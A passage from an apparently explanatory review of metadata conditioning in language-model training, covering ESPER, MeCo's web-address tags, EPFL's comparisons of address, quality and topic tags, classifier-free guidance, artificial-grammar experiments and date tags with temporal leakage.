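although it could have had 1 every time. More data would not help, because the proportions would stay the same. If B's prize were 2 instead of 1, a request for the highest return in the data would make the model choose B every time and lose 2 on average.

The tag hides B's losses. Among the records with a return of 1, lottery B always wins. Paster and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a perfect fit, a model can reliably achieve a requested result if and only if

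p(next state | history, action, tag) = p(next state | history, action)

The tag must not carry information about chance events that the player can't control. In the example, B's chance of winning is 1 given the tag and 0.5 without it, so the condition fails.

Their fix, called ESPER, replaces the return of each record with an average over similar records. A neural network sorts the records into groups that help to predict the player's actions. A second network is trained to predict from the groups what the environment does next, and the first network is penalised when the second succeeds. The groups therefore reflect how the player acted rather than how lucky it was. In the lottery example, all plays of A would get the tag 1 and all plays of B the tag −2.5, so a request for 1 would always select A.

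In a similar gambling game with three choices, the best average return was −0.02 with ordinary return tags and 1.0 with ESPER. In a simplified version of the number puzzle 2048, the model succeeded in 57% of games with ordinary tags and 81% with ESPER. Increasing the data twentyfold, to 5 million steps, did not improve the model with ordinary tags. But ESPER needs a reasonably accurate model of the environment, and its results can vary with the training settings and with how the records happen to be grouped.

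The objection is weaker for tags that grade the text itself. In the experiments of Lu and colleagues and Korbak and colleagues, the score depended only on text that the model could control, so no chance event after the writing could change it. Luck could still affect the score through the classifier's mistakes. If the classifier wrongly gives a bad sentence a good score, the model learns to write more sentences like it.

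Tags based on other people's reactions are more exposed to luck. Paster and colleagues name conversation as a task with uncertain outcomes, and a poor answer may still get a friendly reply or a high mark from a lenient rater. SteerLM reduces the effect of lenient raters by replacing individual ratings with predicted ones. Like ESPER's averages, these predictions depend less on luck in a single case.

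## Web addresses as tags in pretraining, 2025 to 2026

Until 2023, researchers mostly used tags to steer a model, so a tag helped only when someone put it before the prompt. In 2025, Gao and colleagues at Princeton University used tags to make pretraining more efficient, so that the finished model would do better even on prompts without a tag. They called their method MeCo, short for Metadata Conditioning then Cooldown.

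MeCo tags each page with its web address. Addresses are readily available because most pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive that stores web pages with their addresses. The address is meant to help the model distinguish different kinds of text during training, such as memes about Tim Cook and biographies of him.

### The recipe

MeCo has two stages:

1. For the first 90% of training, each document follows a line with the site's domain name, such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org". The loss covers only the document's own tokens.
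2. For the last 10%, the cooldown, the model trains on documents without addresses.

The cooldown continues the same training run. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters, keeps falling on the same schedule. In the main experiments, the cooldown used documents the model had not seen before. In a run of 160 billion tokens, the first stage uses 144 billion and the cooldown uses 16 billion.

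### What the addresses gained

In the main test, Gao and colleagues trained models with 1.6 billion parameters on DCLM, a collection of web text already filtered for quality. They then tested the models on ten sets of questions about knowledge and reasoning, using prompts with five worked examples and no web addresses. Ordinary training on 160 billion tokens gave an average score of 55.7. MeCo averaged 56.7 with the same amount of data. This matched ordinary training on 240 billion tokens with a third less data and computing, a saving of 768 hours on a high-end graphics processor.

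MeCo's lead was small at first and grew to between 1.0 and 1.5 points in the last 40% of training. After 128 billion tokens, MeCo had already passed the ordinary model's final score. Filtering the training text again with a quality classifier raised the ordinary model's score only to 56.0, probably because the same classifier had already removed most of the poor text from DCLM.

Scores rose on seven of the ten tests and fell on three. The score on OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science, rose by 5.2 points, which accounted for about half of the net gain. The average gain on the other nine tests was about 0.5 points.

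Gao and colleagues repeated the comparison with other model sizes and other collections of web text.

| Parameters | Training text | Ordinary training | MeCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 160 billion tokens of DCLM | 51.5 | 51.7 |
| 1.6 billion | 160 billion tokens of DCLM | 55.7 | 56.7 |
| 3 billion | 160 billion tokens of DCLM | 59.2 | 59.8 |
| 8 billion | 80 billion tokens of DCLM | 57.8 | 58.4 |
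| 1.6 billion | 160 billion tokens of RefinedWeb | 53.2 | 54.0 |
| 1.6 billion | 160 billion tokens of C4 | 50.5 | 51.6 |

MeCo did better in all six comparisons. If addresses made no difference and each comparison were a coin toss, this would happen one time in 64. The size of the gain is less certain. Gao and colleagues suggest that models with over a billion parameters benefit more than smaller ones, but they call the trend noisy, and the gain does not grow steadily with model size. The largest model had half as much text as the others and a lower learning rate, because its training was unstable.

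Each model was trained only once because pretraining is expensive. Repeating the last tenth of one ordinary run with different data gave an estimate of how much scores vary by chance. The average scores were 55.7, 55.5 and 55.6. This spread probably understates the variation between complete runs, because all three models shared the first 90% of their training.

MeCo did not improve perplexity, which was 13.3, compared with 13.2 for ordinary training on the same amount of text. This fits Higuchi and colleagues' results on artificial text, which also showed that tagged training did harm when prompts were short. The better test scores therefore do not come from better prediction of web text in general, and Gao and colleagues say they don't know how the addresses help.

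The way training text is packed also affected the result. Each training sequence holds up to 8,192 tokens and usually contains several unrelated documents. In the main runs, the model could not use the other documents when predicting text in one of them. When Gao and colleagues removed this restriction, the score for ordinary training fell to 55.0, while MeCo's stayed almost level at 56.6. An address at the start of each document may help the model ignore the unrelated text before it.

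An independent test supported the use of web addresses, but not MeCo's particular method. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan and colleagues used different training text and test software and could not reproduce MeCo's gain. MeCo and ordinary training both averaged 46.7. But when they used full addresses and mixed in untagged text throughout, the model needed only 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion.

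### Why the cooldown is needed

When every training document had an address and there was no cooldown, the model averaged 50.3 on prompts without addresses, more than five points below ordinary training, because such prompts were unfamiliar input. Two tests accounted for about three-quarters of the drop. Scores fell from 64.8 to 37.2 on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, and from 42.7 to 28.8 on ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions. Most other scores fell by a few points, but the score for avoiding common misconceptions rose from 35.2 to 41.0.

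Gao and colleagues also tried spreading the 10% of untagged text evenly over the whole run. This gave 56.4, compared with 56.7 for MeCo, which puts the same share at the end. With single runs, a difference of 0.3 is weak evidence that either arrangement is better. Including some untagged text rather than none made a much larger difference.

A longer cooldown leaves less training with addresses. Scores were 56.7 with a 10% cooldown, 56.8 with 20% and 56.2 with 30%. Gao and colleagues chose 10% and note that the best length may depend on model size and the amount of text.

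### Steering by real and invented addresses

After the cooldown, the model can still use an address. Gao and colleagues made up an address to suit each test, such as www.factquizmaster.com for OpenBookQA and www.socialskillsassessment.com for questions about social situations. They did not try several and keep the best, which would have inflated the scores. With these addresses before the prompts, MeCo's average score rose from 56.7 to 57.2, while the ordinary model's hardly changed (55.7 to 55.8). But on ARC-Easy, the easier set of science questions, MeCo's score fell from 75.7 to 74.2.

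The model can use familiar parts of an invented address, as CTRL could with made-up CNN addresses. For example, an address containing "quiz" resembles those of real quiz sites.

The effect was larger when the prompts contained no worked examples. For this test, Gao and colleagues used two real sites: the trivia site factmonster.com and the forum 4chan.org, which is known for offensive posts.

| Address before the prompt | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
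|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6 | 43.2 | 54.7 | 48.4 |
| boards.4chan.org | 66.7 | 41.1 | 53.6 | 47.8 |
| www.factmonster.com | 70.7 | 45.7 | 60.9 | 52.4 |

On CommonsenseQA, the score was 7.3 points higher with the trivia site's address than with the forum's. Most of this difference arose because the trivia address raised the score, since the forum's address lowered it by only 1.1 points.

Worked examples and a suitable address both show the model what kind of text should follow, so each helps less when the other is present. With five examples and no address, MeCo scored 63.8 on CommonsenseQA. The trivia address alone improved the score about two-thirds as much as the examples did.

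An address could also make the output less toxic. Gao and colleagues had each model write 4,096 short texts without a prompt and scored them with Detoxify, a toxicity classifier. Putting en.wikipedia.org before the text lowered the average toxicity score of both the ordinary model and the MeCo model, with a larger drop for MeCo. The ordinary model presumably responded to the address because Wikipedia addresses also occur within ordinary web text.

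Generation without a prompt is an easy test, however. In CTRL, half a sentence of web text had cancelled most of the Wikipedia code's effect, and Gao and colleagues did not test whether the Wikipedia address still works when the prompt is offensive.

### Random strings in place of addresses

Gao and colleagues trained more models with other tags to find out which part of the address helps the model learn. Each model had 1.6 billion parameters and was trained on the same amount of text, and the tests again used no tags.

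| Tag in training | Example | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 55.7 |
| Ending of the domain name | org | 56.2 |
| Domain name for the most frequent 2% of sites only | en.wikipedia.org or "unknown" | 56.3 |
| Domain name for the most frequent 0.2% of sites only | en.wikipedia.org or "unknown" | 56.4 |
| Topic written by a language model | Technology leader biography | 56.6 |
| Domain name (MeCo) | en.wikipedia.org | 56.7 |
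| Random string for each address | 7dsjuj3a-olp0 | 56.7 |
| Full address | en.wikipedia.org/wiki/Bill_Gates | 56.8 |

Random strings did as well as real names. A random string contains no information about a site, but it is the same for every page from that site. Gao and colleagues conclude that the tag helps learning by grouping documents, and that the group's name does not need to be meaningful.

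The groups can be very small. English Wikipedia, the largest site in DCLM, has only 0.26% of the documents, and sites outside the most frequent 2% supply about a third of the text. Marking all these small sites as "unknown" lowered the score slightly, so rare addresses seem to help too. But the model with names for 2% of sites scored 0.1 below the one with names for only 0.2%, so differences of this size are probably noise.

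Grouping documents by topic also worked, so the groups don't have to be websites. But labeling every document with a topic took about 1,500 GPU-hours, roughly as much as pretraining the model.

The meaning of the name still matters for steering. A user could look up the random string for Wikipedia, but could not invent one for a quiz site that never existed. A random string also lacks information that a real address contains, such as a country ending. *MAPLE* (2026), a study of place tags, suggests that the address probably carries most of the geographic signal in news metadata.

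The result with random strings also rules out copying as the explanation for the better test scores. A full address often contains words from the page's title, which the model can copy to predict the text. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan and colleagues attribute the faster fall in training loss with full addresses to this copying. Random strings contain no words to copy, yet test scores still improved.

Grouping may not be the whole explanation. Fan and colleagues also put the same five new tokens before nearly every training sequence, so the tokens could not indicate which documents belonged together. This model averaged 47.1, compared with 46.7 for ordinary training and 47.2 for domain names. It used the five tokens to different degrees in good and poor text, which suggests that it had learned to sort documents by quality without a label.

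### Source tokens and memory capacity

Gao and colleagues tentatively suggest that training with addresses may lead the model to learn more from useful sources than from poor ones, or that it may give the model a better-organised representation of the text, regardless of the quality of each source.

An earlier experiment supports the first hypothesis. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many facts a model can store. They generated short biographies of invented people with random birth dates, universities, employers and other attributes. Because the facts were random, the researchers could use a model's accuracy in reproducing them to calculate how many bits of information it must have stored. GPT-2-style models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact occurred 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it occurred 100 times.

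Allen-Zhu and Li then diluted the useful biographies with junk. An eighth of the training tokens came from biographies of the people whose facts they would test. The rest came from biographies drawn from a pool of 100 million other people, each of whom appeared less than once on average, so the model could learn almost nothing about them. Each useful fact still occurred 100 times, but the model's capacity for these facts fell by a factor of up to 20. When the researchers put one special token before each useful biography, capacity fell by only a factor of 2.

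At these rates, a model with 100 million parameters would store about 100 million bits without junk, 5 million with junk, and 50 million with junk and the token. With the token and 300 occurrences of each fact, a model stored as much as it had with 100 occurrences and no junk. But this took 24 times as much training text, because each fact occurred three times as often and each occurrence came with seven times its length in junk.

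Nobody had labelled the token as a sign of useful text, so the model could learn its value only from the fact that biographies with the token were repeated and the others were not. Without the token, the two kinds of biography look alike, and each adjustment for a person who never appears again probably disturbs what the model has stored about someone else. Junk that repeated the biographies of only 1,000 people did no harm, which fits this account because a model can soon learn those few people, after which they cause little further adjustment.

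Allen-Zhu and Li proposed adding domain names to all pretraining text, which is close to what MeCo does. MeCo's improvement is much smaller than one might expect from their experiment. Real web text comes from a vast number of sources, with no sharp line between useful text and junk, and filtering had already removed much of the poor text from DCLM. Most of the ten tests also require more than memory. MeCo gained only 0.2 points on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, so greater memory capacity is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

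A second experiment shows that even a random string can come to mark a reliable source. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on definitions such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "qwerty" is a random tag and "xyz" is an alias for Cleopatra. The training data also contained questions and answers about each alias. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the answers, while those with another tag never did.

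The researchers then trained the model on definitions of new aliases, without any questions about them. The model then answered questions about a new alias better if its definition had the reliable tag. The difference was small but persisted over 20 repetitions, so the tag had changed how much the model learned from a text, as the first hypothesis requires. However, when asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better if the definition had a completely new tag than if it had the reliable one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain this result.

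### Metadata in Step 3.5 Flash

By 2026, developers were using the method at a much larger scale. The Chinese company StepFun pretrained the model in *Step 3.5 Flash* on about 17.6 trillion tokens, 110 times as many as in MeCo's main test.

The metadata string gives the content type, language, domain and source, so it also works for material without a web address, such as books. The company's data pipeline already labelled web pages by site and category, so at least part of the string probably took little extra work to produce.

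Unlike MeCo's addresses, the string counted towards the loss until StepFun began masking it after about 3.8 trillion tokens, a little over a fifth of pretraining. StepFun marks this change on its plot of the training loss, but the plot cannot show whether masking helped. The average loss includes the string's tokens before the change and excludes them afterwards, so it could shift even if the model predicted the documents as well as before. StepFun bases its use of metadata on earlier research and reports no comparison with a model trained without the string, so how much the string contributed to this model's performance is unknown.

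## Which metadata helps and when it hurts, 2025

Gao and colleagues found that topic labels written by a language model helped pretraining about as much as web addresses did. But in May 2025, Fan and colleagues at the Swiss university EPFL reported in *URLs Help, Topics Guide* that addresses made training faster and topic labels did not. In a follow-up that November, they traced much of the disagreement to how detailed the labels were. By then, experiments with artificial languages had shown that tags can also do harm when the prompt is short.

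### Addresses for speed, topics for steering

Fan and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They compared three kinds of tag:

- the full web address
- a whole number for educational quality, with 5 as the highest
- a topic and a format, such as "Health" and "Knowledge Article", each from a list of 24, which makes 576 combinations.

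In tests without tags, with five worked examples in each prompt, ordinary training averaged 46.7 over nine question sets. Training with addresses averaged 47.8, with quality scores 46.6, and with topics and formats 46.7. Combining tags didn't help, as an address with a quality score averaged 46.1 and an address with a topic and format 46.7. Fan and colleagues suggest that the groups a model forms from addresses may conflict with the fixed categories.

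The topic labels helped when they were also in the prompt. Adding a suitable topic and format before each question raised the average of the model trained on these labels from 46.7 to 47.5. Adding a suitable address raised the address model's average from 47.8 to 48.3, and adding the highest quality score raised the quality model's average from 46.6 to 47.0.

### Classifier-free guidance

Users can also strengthen a tag's effect with classifier-free guidance, a method from image generation. Earlier image generators used a separate classifier to steer the image towards the desired label, much as PPLM does for text. Ho and Salimans's *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) removed the classifier by training one network both with the label and with an empty token in its place. *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (Sanchez, Fan and colleagues, 2023) adapted the method to language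 models.

The aim is to sample from p(x) · p(c | x)^γ, where x is the text, c is the tag and γ sets the strength. By Bayes' rule, p(c | x) is proportional to p(x | c) / p(x), and the language model can supply both of these. For a candidate token v after the text x, the formula becomes

p_new(v) ∝ p(v | x) · [p(v | x, c) / p(v | x)]^γ

In terms of the model's raw scores, this is

z + γ(z_c − z)

where z is the score without the tag and z_c the score with it. If γ is 0, the tag has no effect, and if γ is 1, the result is the ordinary prediction with the tag. Larger values exaggerate the tag's effect, and negative ones push the text away from it. GeDi and DExperts use a similar contrast, but they need one or two extra models to compute it.

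Suppose the text so far is "Julius Caesar was assassinated because he" and the tag describes a fashion blog. The tag raises the probability of "wore" from 0.001 to 0.01 and lowers that of "wanted" from 0.1 to 0.05 (these numbers are invented). The tag makes "wore" ten times as likely, so with γ = 2 its new value is 0.001 × 10² = 0.1. The table gives the values before the program rescales them to add up to 1 over the whole vocabulary.

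| γ | "wore" | "wanted" | "wore" divided by "wanted" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| 1.5 | 0.032 | 0.035 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 4 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.006 | 1,600 |

Fan and colleagues tried a similar prompt with the tag for a personal blog about fashion and beauty. With γ = 1, the generated explanation was that the assassins feared Caesar's power, and the text then moved on to Roman clothing. With γ = 2, the reason was "his taste in makeup", and with γ = 4 it was that "he wore too much jewelry". High values can favor words that fit the tag even if they continue the prompt poorly.

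The method also works on models trained without tags, because any language model can make a prediction with or without part of its prompt. Sanchez and colleagues used the prompt itself as the condition. With γ = 1.5, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model improved from 73.6% to 81.3% on LAMBADA, a test of guessing a passage's last word, but fell from 56.0% to 52.7% on trivia questions. Small increases in γ raised accuracy on arithmetic problems, but large ones lowered it, even though more of the answers had the required form. Guidance also nearly doubles the computation, since the model makes two predictions for every token.

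Fan and colleagues tested guidance with metadata tags by having their models write 64-token continuations of 50 prompts about health and 50 about history. GPT-4o rated each continuation from 1 to 10 for coherence, correctness, plausibility and relevance. The table compares models trained with each tag to a model that had ordinary training. Guidance used γ = 1.5.

| Prompts | Tag | Tagged training, no tag in prompt | Tagged training, tag in prompt | Tagged training, guidance | Ordinary training, guidance |
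|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Address | 8.19 | 8.14 | 8.70 | 8.12 |
| Health | Topic and format | 8.01 | 8.26 | 9.07 | 7.66 |
| Health | Quality | 8.20 | 8.20 | 8.69 | 8.09 |
| History | Address | 5.70 | 5.80 | 6.73 | 6.45 |
| History | Topic and format | 5.35 | 5.23 | 7.15 | 6.04 |
| History | Quality | 5.36 | 5.67 | 6.45 | 7.04 |

Putting the tag before the prompt made little difference, but guidance raised the tagged models' ratings in all six rows, with the largest gains for the topic and format tags. Guidance worked better after tagged training in every case except the quality tag on history prompts, where the ordinary model did better.

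These ratings measure the general quality of an answer, so they do not show how often the model wrote in the requested format. Fan and colleagues also chose γ by comparing GPT-4o's ratings at different values, which may have favoured guidance slightly.

Text in a more suitable style was not always more accurate. Guided by the web address of a medical news site, the model continued "Paris is known for" with a list of medical discoveries that included insulin and the X-ray. Insulin was discovered in Toronto and X-rays in Würzburg.

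### Fine and coarse tags

In November, Fan and colleagues published *Beyond URLs*, which used the same model size and training text but added more detailed tags. The original quality tag had only three values, because FineWeb-Edu keeps only pages whose score rounds to 3 or more. The new version multiplied the unrounded score by ten, which gave whole numbers from 25 to 50. For the detailed topic tags, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters wrote a free-form description of each page, such as "quantum physics, research paper".

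The table gives average scores on the same nine tests, again without tags and with five worked examples. Fan and colleagues averaged three random seeds for each set-up that beat ordinary training.

| Tag in training | Tag before the text | Tag after the text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | |
| Full address | 47.7 | 46.8 |
| Quality, 3 values | 46.6 | 47.1 |
| Quality, 26 values | 47.3 | 46.8 |
| Topic and format, 576 combinations | 46.7 | 46.7 |
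| Topic and format, free wording | 47.3 | 47.3 |
| Five empty tokens | 47.1 | |

When placed before the text, both detailed tags helped, but the two coarse ones had no effect. With the detailed quality score, the model needed 60 billion tokens to match ordinary training on 100 billion, the same saving as with addresses. With free-form topics, it passed that level after 80 billion.

This largely explains the disagreement with Gao and colleagues. They also used free-form topics, written by a Llama model of the same size with a very similar instruction, whereas the first EPFL study had used fixed categories. Gao and colleagues also compared their topics with domain names, not full addresses. When Fan and colleagues used only the domain name, the average was 47.2, compared with 47.3 for free-form topics. Both groups therefore found that free-form topics and domain names helped about equally.

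The finer quality score helped with only 26 values, while the fixed topics and formats did not help despite having 576 combinations, so detail can't simply mean the number of possible tags. The quality score may have helped more because small differences in quality take longer to show, whereas a page's broad topic is usually clear from its first sentence, so a topic tag adds little.

Fan and colleagues tested whether detailed tags improve a model's internal representation of a text. They trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a page's topic from the model's internal state about 100 tokens into the page. The probe was slightly but consistently more accurate for models trained with detailed tags than for those trained with coarse ones, and least accurate for the ordinary model. The ordinary model also came last in further tests of topic, quality and authorship. These results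 suggest that tags help a model sort its training text, but they don't show how that leads to better answers.

Combining two helpful tags worked no better than using one. With both an address and a detailed quality score, the model learned faster at first but ended up about level with a model trained the ordinary way. Placing the address before the text and the coarse quality score after the text worked no better than using the address alone.

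The parts of an address complemented each other. The domain name alone averaged 47.2 and the rest of the path 46.9, compared with 47.7 for the whole address. The opening "https://" averaged 46.6, so it did not help by itself, yet it received most of the model's attention to the address. Attention is the weight a Transformer gives each earlier token when making a prediction, and models often put much of it on a fixed token near the start, whatever that token means. High attention to part of a tag is therefore weak evidence that the part is useful.

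### Tags after the text and empty tokens

Learning to predict a tag after the text may encourage the model to represent the page's topic or quality. Free-form topics and coarse quality scores worked best in this position. With either one, training on 80 billion tokens matched ordinary training on 100 billion.

Here the coarse quality score did better than the detailed one. The model had learned to predict the detailed score very accurately, and Fan and colleagues suspect that it became too specialised. Their probes fit this explanation. The model that predicted detailed scores was as good as the coarse-score model or slightly better at representing quality, but worse at representing topics.

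The model trained with the same five empty tokens before nearly every sequence seems to have learned to use them as a sign of quality. It can do this because training adjusts the tokens' internal vectors, and the model can weight those vectors differently for each word of the text.

Fan and colleagues gave the model artificial documents of low, medium and high quality. In the last layer, high-quality documents drew much less on the fourth token than the others. Topic and format showed no such pattern.

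### Grammars with hidden rules

All these tests used prompts with five worked examples. Higuchi and colleagues had shown in April 2025 that whether tagged training helps can depend on the length of the prompt. They generated their text from artificial grammars so that they would know its hidden source exactly.

Each text begins as a single symbol. At each of five levels, the rules replace every symbol with two or three symbols of the next level, so the finished text has between 32 and 243 tokens. In a grammar with only two levels, the rules might turn S into A B, then A into 0 0 and B into 1 0 1, producing the text 0 0 1 0 1.

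Each level has two alternative sets of rules, and a coin toss picks one for each text. The five tosses produce 2⁵ = 32 grammars, which stand for different sources of web text. A tag of five tokens can reveal the results of the tosses. Higuchi and colleagues trained models with tags that revealed the first 0, 1, 3 or 5 results and left the remaining tokens blank. Half of the training texts had five blanks, so every model also trained on texts without metadata.

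In the main test, the tag was always blank. The model completed a new text from its first few tokens, and a program checked whether the whole text followed the rules. The check was lenient because it also accepted texts that mixed the two sets of rules at the same level. The table gives the share of correct texts.

| Levels revealed in training | 1-token prompt | 5 tokens | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
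|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000 | 0.810 | 0.834 | 0.816 | 0.834 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.802 | 0.820 | 0.884 | 0.860 |
| 3 | 0.000 | 0.072 | 0.884 | 0.878 | 0.856 |
| 5 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.740 | 0.830 | 0.824 |

With a five-token prompt, the untagged model was right 81% of the time, while the model trained with complete tags was never right. At ten tokens, the model with three levels had passed the untagged one. At 25 tokens, all the tagged models at least matched the untagged one, and those with one or three levels were slightly ahead.

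This problem did not show up in the average loss, which was 0.887 for all four models after five tokens of text. Loss measures one prediction at a time on correct text, whereas a generated text fails the check if it contains a single wrong token.

The scores for short prompts may rest on few distinct outputs. The score of 0.200 for a one-token prompt has a standard deviation of 0.400, which is what five runs would produce if one always succeeded and the other four always failed. That would happen if a model wrote the same continuation every time. The size of the gap at five tokens is therefore less certain than its direction.

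### Less practice at guessing the source

Without a tag, a model has to guess the source of a prompt, here the grammar, and then continue the text. Higuchi and colleagues attribute the gap to how much practice the model gets at each task during training. It practices both tasks on untagged texts but only continuation on fully tagged ones, because the tag already reveals the grammar. A model trained with tags should therefore be worse at guessing the grammar but better at continuing the text once it has guessed correctly.

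Probes supported this account. Higuchi and colleagues trained classifiers to read the toss results from each model's internal state. After five tokens, the classifiers did no better than chance on the models trained with three or five levels of tags, but better than chance on the untagged model. The gap had mostly closed after 50 to 100 tokens. By then the text itself had revealed the grammar, so the lack of practice no longer mattered much.

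The effect was surprisingly large, given that half of the training texts had no tag. Higuchi and colleagues used this mixture throughout, so their results do not show whether more untagged text would have removed the penalty.

They advise against tags that reveal much more than a typical prompt would. This seems to conflict with the benefit of detailed tags in *Beyond URLs*, but a complete tag in the artificial data identifies the grammar exactly, while even a full web address leaves most of a page's content unknown.

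### The same test on real text

Fan and colleagues ran their first set of tests both with and without worked examples. The model with ordinary training averaged 46.7 in both cases. The table shows how far above or below that average each model trained with tags scored when the prompts had no tags.

| Tag in training | No worked examples | Five worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| Address | +0.2 | +1.1 |
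| Quality | −0.9 | −0.1 |
| Topic and format | −0.4 | 0.0 |
| Address and quality | −0.9 | −0.6 |
| Address, topic and format | −0.7 | 0.0 |
| All of these | −0.5 | −0.7 |
| Domain name, then cooldown (MeCo) | −0.5 | 0.0 |

Six of the seven tagged models did better relative to ordinary training when the prompts included worked examples. This fits the results on artificial grammars, although the differences are far smaller. Even a question without examples is usually longer than five tokens and contains words that reveal its subject. Worked examples also show the model what form the answer should take, so prompt length may not be the only cause.

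MeCo's published gains do not settle the question. Gao and colleagues gave the models five worked examples in their main tests, and when they compared web addresses without examples, they did not include an ordinary model.

### Quality labels in the prompt

If the user supplies the tag, the model doesn't have to guess it. This lowered the loss on the artificial grammars, and coarse quality labels had a similar effect on real text in *Introspective X Training* (Cui, Lu and colleagues, 2026). The team, at NVIDIA, had a language model grade training documents on a five-step scale. They then trained a model with 7.5 billion parameters on about 106 billion tokens, adding the grades only to selected texts on mathematics and code.

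With a grade before each prompt, the model averaged 48.7 over eight tests, compared with 43.1 for a model trained the ordinary way. Its score on school mathematics problems rose from 35.8 to 50.2. In related runs that continued training an existing model, Cui and colleagues found that a model trained with grades did about as well as the ordinary one when the prompt had no grade. This agrees with the EPFL result that coarse quality tags do not help when the prompt omits them.

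Cui and colleagues also replaced the grades with written critiques of one or two sentences, and the average rose from 53.1 to 55.7 in a run that continued from an existing model. They credit the richer feedback, but critiques in the prompt also helped the ordinary model, which averaged 46.8 when the researchers could put a grade before the prompt and 49.6 when they could use a critique. The model trained with tags therefore led by 6.3 points with grades and 6.1 with critiques, so the critiques may have helped more as prompts than as training tags.

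## Whether a date can limit what a model knows, 2024 to 2026

People give a model a date either to get the answer that was right in that year or to get an answer that uses nothing people learned later. The date prefix that Dhingra and colleagues added to T5 helped the model pick the right answer for a given year, but the model's parameters still contained information from later articles. When knowledge from after the stated date affects an answer, researchers call it temporal leakage.

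A model given a date tag can still mention later events, because it only approximates each year's text and fills the gaps with patterns from other years. The same sharing lets it carry lasting facts from one year to another. In theory, a tag alone could prevent leakage. A model that perfectly matched the texts tagged 2015 would never mention an event of 2016, because no text from 2015 does.

Leakage is a serious problem for testing forecasts. Waiting for events to happen can take years, so researchers often ask a model about past events as if the outcome were still unknown. If the model has read about the outcome, a good score may reflect memory instead of foresight. Economists call this lookahead bias, and it can make a trading strategy that would fail in practice look profitable on past data. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, add that the most capable models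 tend to have the most recent training data, which leaves few past events they haven't read about.

Historians have a similar problem, because a model that has read about the First World War is a poor guide to what people expected in 1913. The software developer Simon Willison quotes a more ambitious question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind: could a model trained on text up to 1911 discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915?

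### Setting the year after pretraining

In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) tried to change which year's facts an already trained model uses in its answers. They turned Wikipedia tables into 20,148 questions, each with at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023. Llama 2, whose training data ran to September 2022, scored highest when they graded its answers against the facts of 2019. Their suggested explanation is that the web had not yet accumulated much text about the most recent years.

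One remedy was a prompt with five example questions and the words "as of year 2022, the answer is". The other was fine-tuning on about 5,000 questions and their answers for the target year, with no date in the text. Zhao and colleagues chose questions that Llama 2 could already sometimes answer correctly, so that training would change which answer it preferred rather than teach it new facts. The table gives F1 scores for the 70-billion-parameter model. In the last column, an answer counts as correct if it was right in any year since 2000.

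| Method | Facts of 2021 | Facts of 2022 | Any year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8 | 17.2 | 55.9 |
| Prompt for 2021 | 25.9 | 19.7 | 56.7 |
| Fine-tuning for 2021 | 29.2 | 20.8 | 56.7 |
| Prompt for 2022 | 23.9 | 27.4 | 54.1 |
| Fine-tuning for 2022 | 23.7 | 27.9 | 55.4 |

The methods shifted the answers towards the target year, but the share of answers that had been correct at some time (last column) hardly changed. Fine-tuning on answers from random years did not shift the model towards a recent year, so the gain did not come from practice with the question format.

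The method also worked for past years. Fine-tuning for 2010 raised the score on that year's facts to as much as 2.8 times the original. But the method only selects among the answers a model has stored, and is not designed to delete those from later years.

### Which year a model assumes

When a prompt contains no date, the year a model treats as current depends on the test. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) used verb tense as one test. They prompted models with "In [year] there" for each year from 1950 to 2050 and compared the probability of "was" and "were" with that of "is", "are" and "will". They took the first year for which the past tense was less likely as the model's current year. Across 13 models without fine-tuning, this year differed from the end of the training data by 0.85 years on average.

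Before fine-tuning, the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2's answers to direct questions about the current year averaged 2011 and varied widely with the questions' wording. After fine-tuning, its answer was always 2023, the most frequent year in the fine-tuning data.

A stated date can change the year a model gives without changing the year its verb tense implies. Van Adrichem and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2 with a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, that named the current year, then put 351 different years into that prompt. The model repeated the new year in 94.6% of cases, but its verb tense matched the new year in only 1.7%. Some larger models did better on tense, but larger size did not always help. A Qwen3.5 model with 27 billion parameters had the best result, matching 53.3% of the years, while the 9-billion-parameter version matched only 1.1%.

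Fine-tuning on text with every year shifted by the same amount moved the year the model stated in all eight attempts, but moved the year implied by its verb tenses to the correct one in only one attempt. Direct edits to the model's parameters could move either year, but not both at once. These results don't measure leakage, because verb tense isn't the same as factual knowledge. They do show that a model can name the requested year correctly while its habits from pretraining remain unchanged.

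### Cutoffs stated in the prompt

The easiest way to ask a model to ignore later events is to tell it to use only information from before a certain date. Li and colleagues tested this with nine models on 477 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. All the models could have read the outcomes of 201 questions, and none could have read the outcomes of the other 276. Li and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower scores are better, and always predicting 50% scores 0.25.

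The models did better on questions whose outcomes they could have read than on the other questions. An instruction to use only knowledge from before 2023 closed 48% of this gap. It closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics, perhaps because elections and wars get so much coverage.

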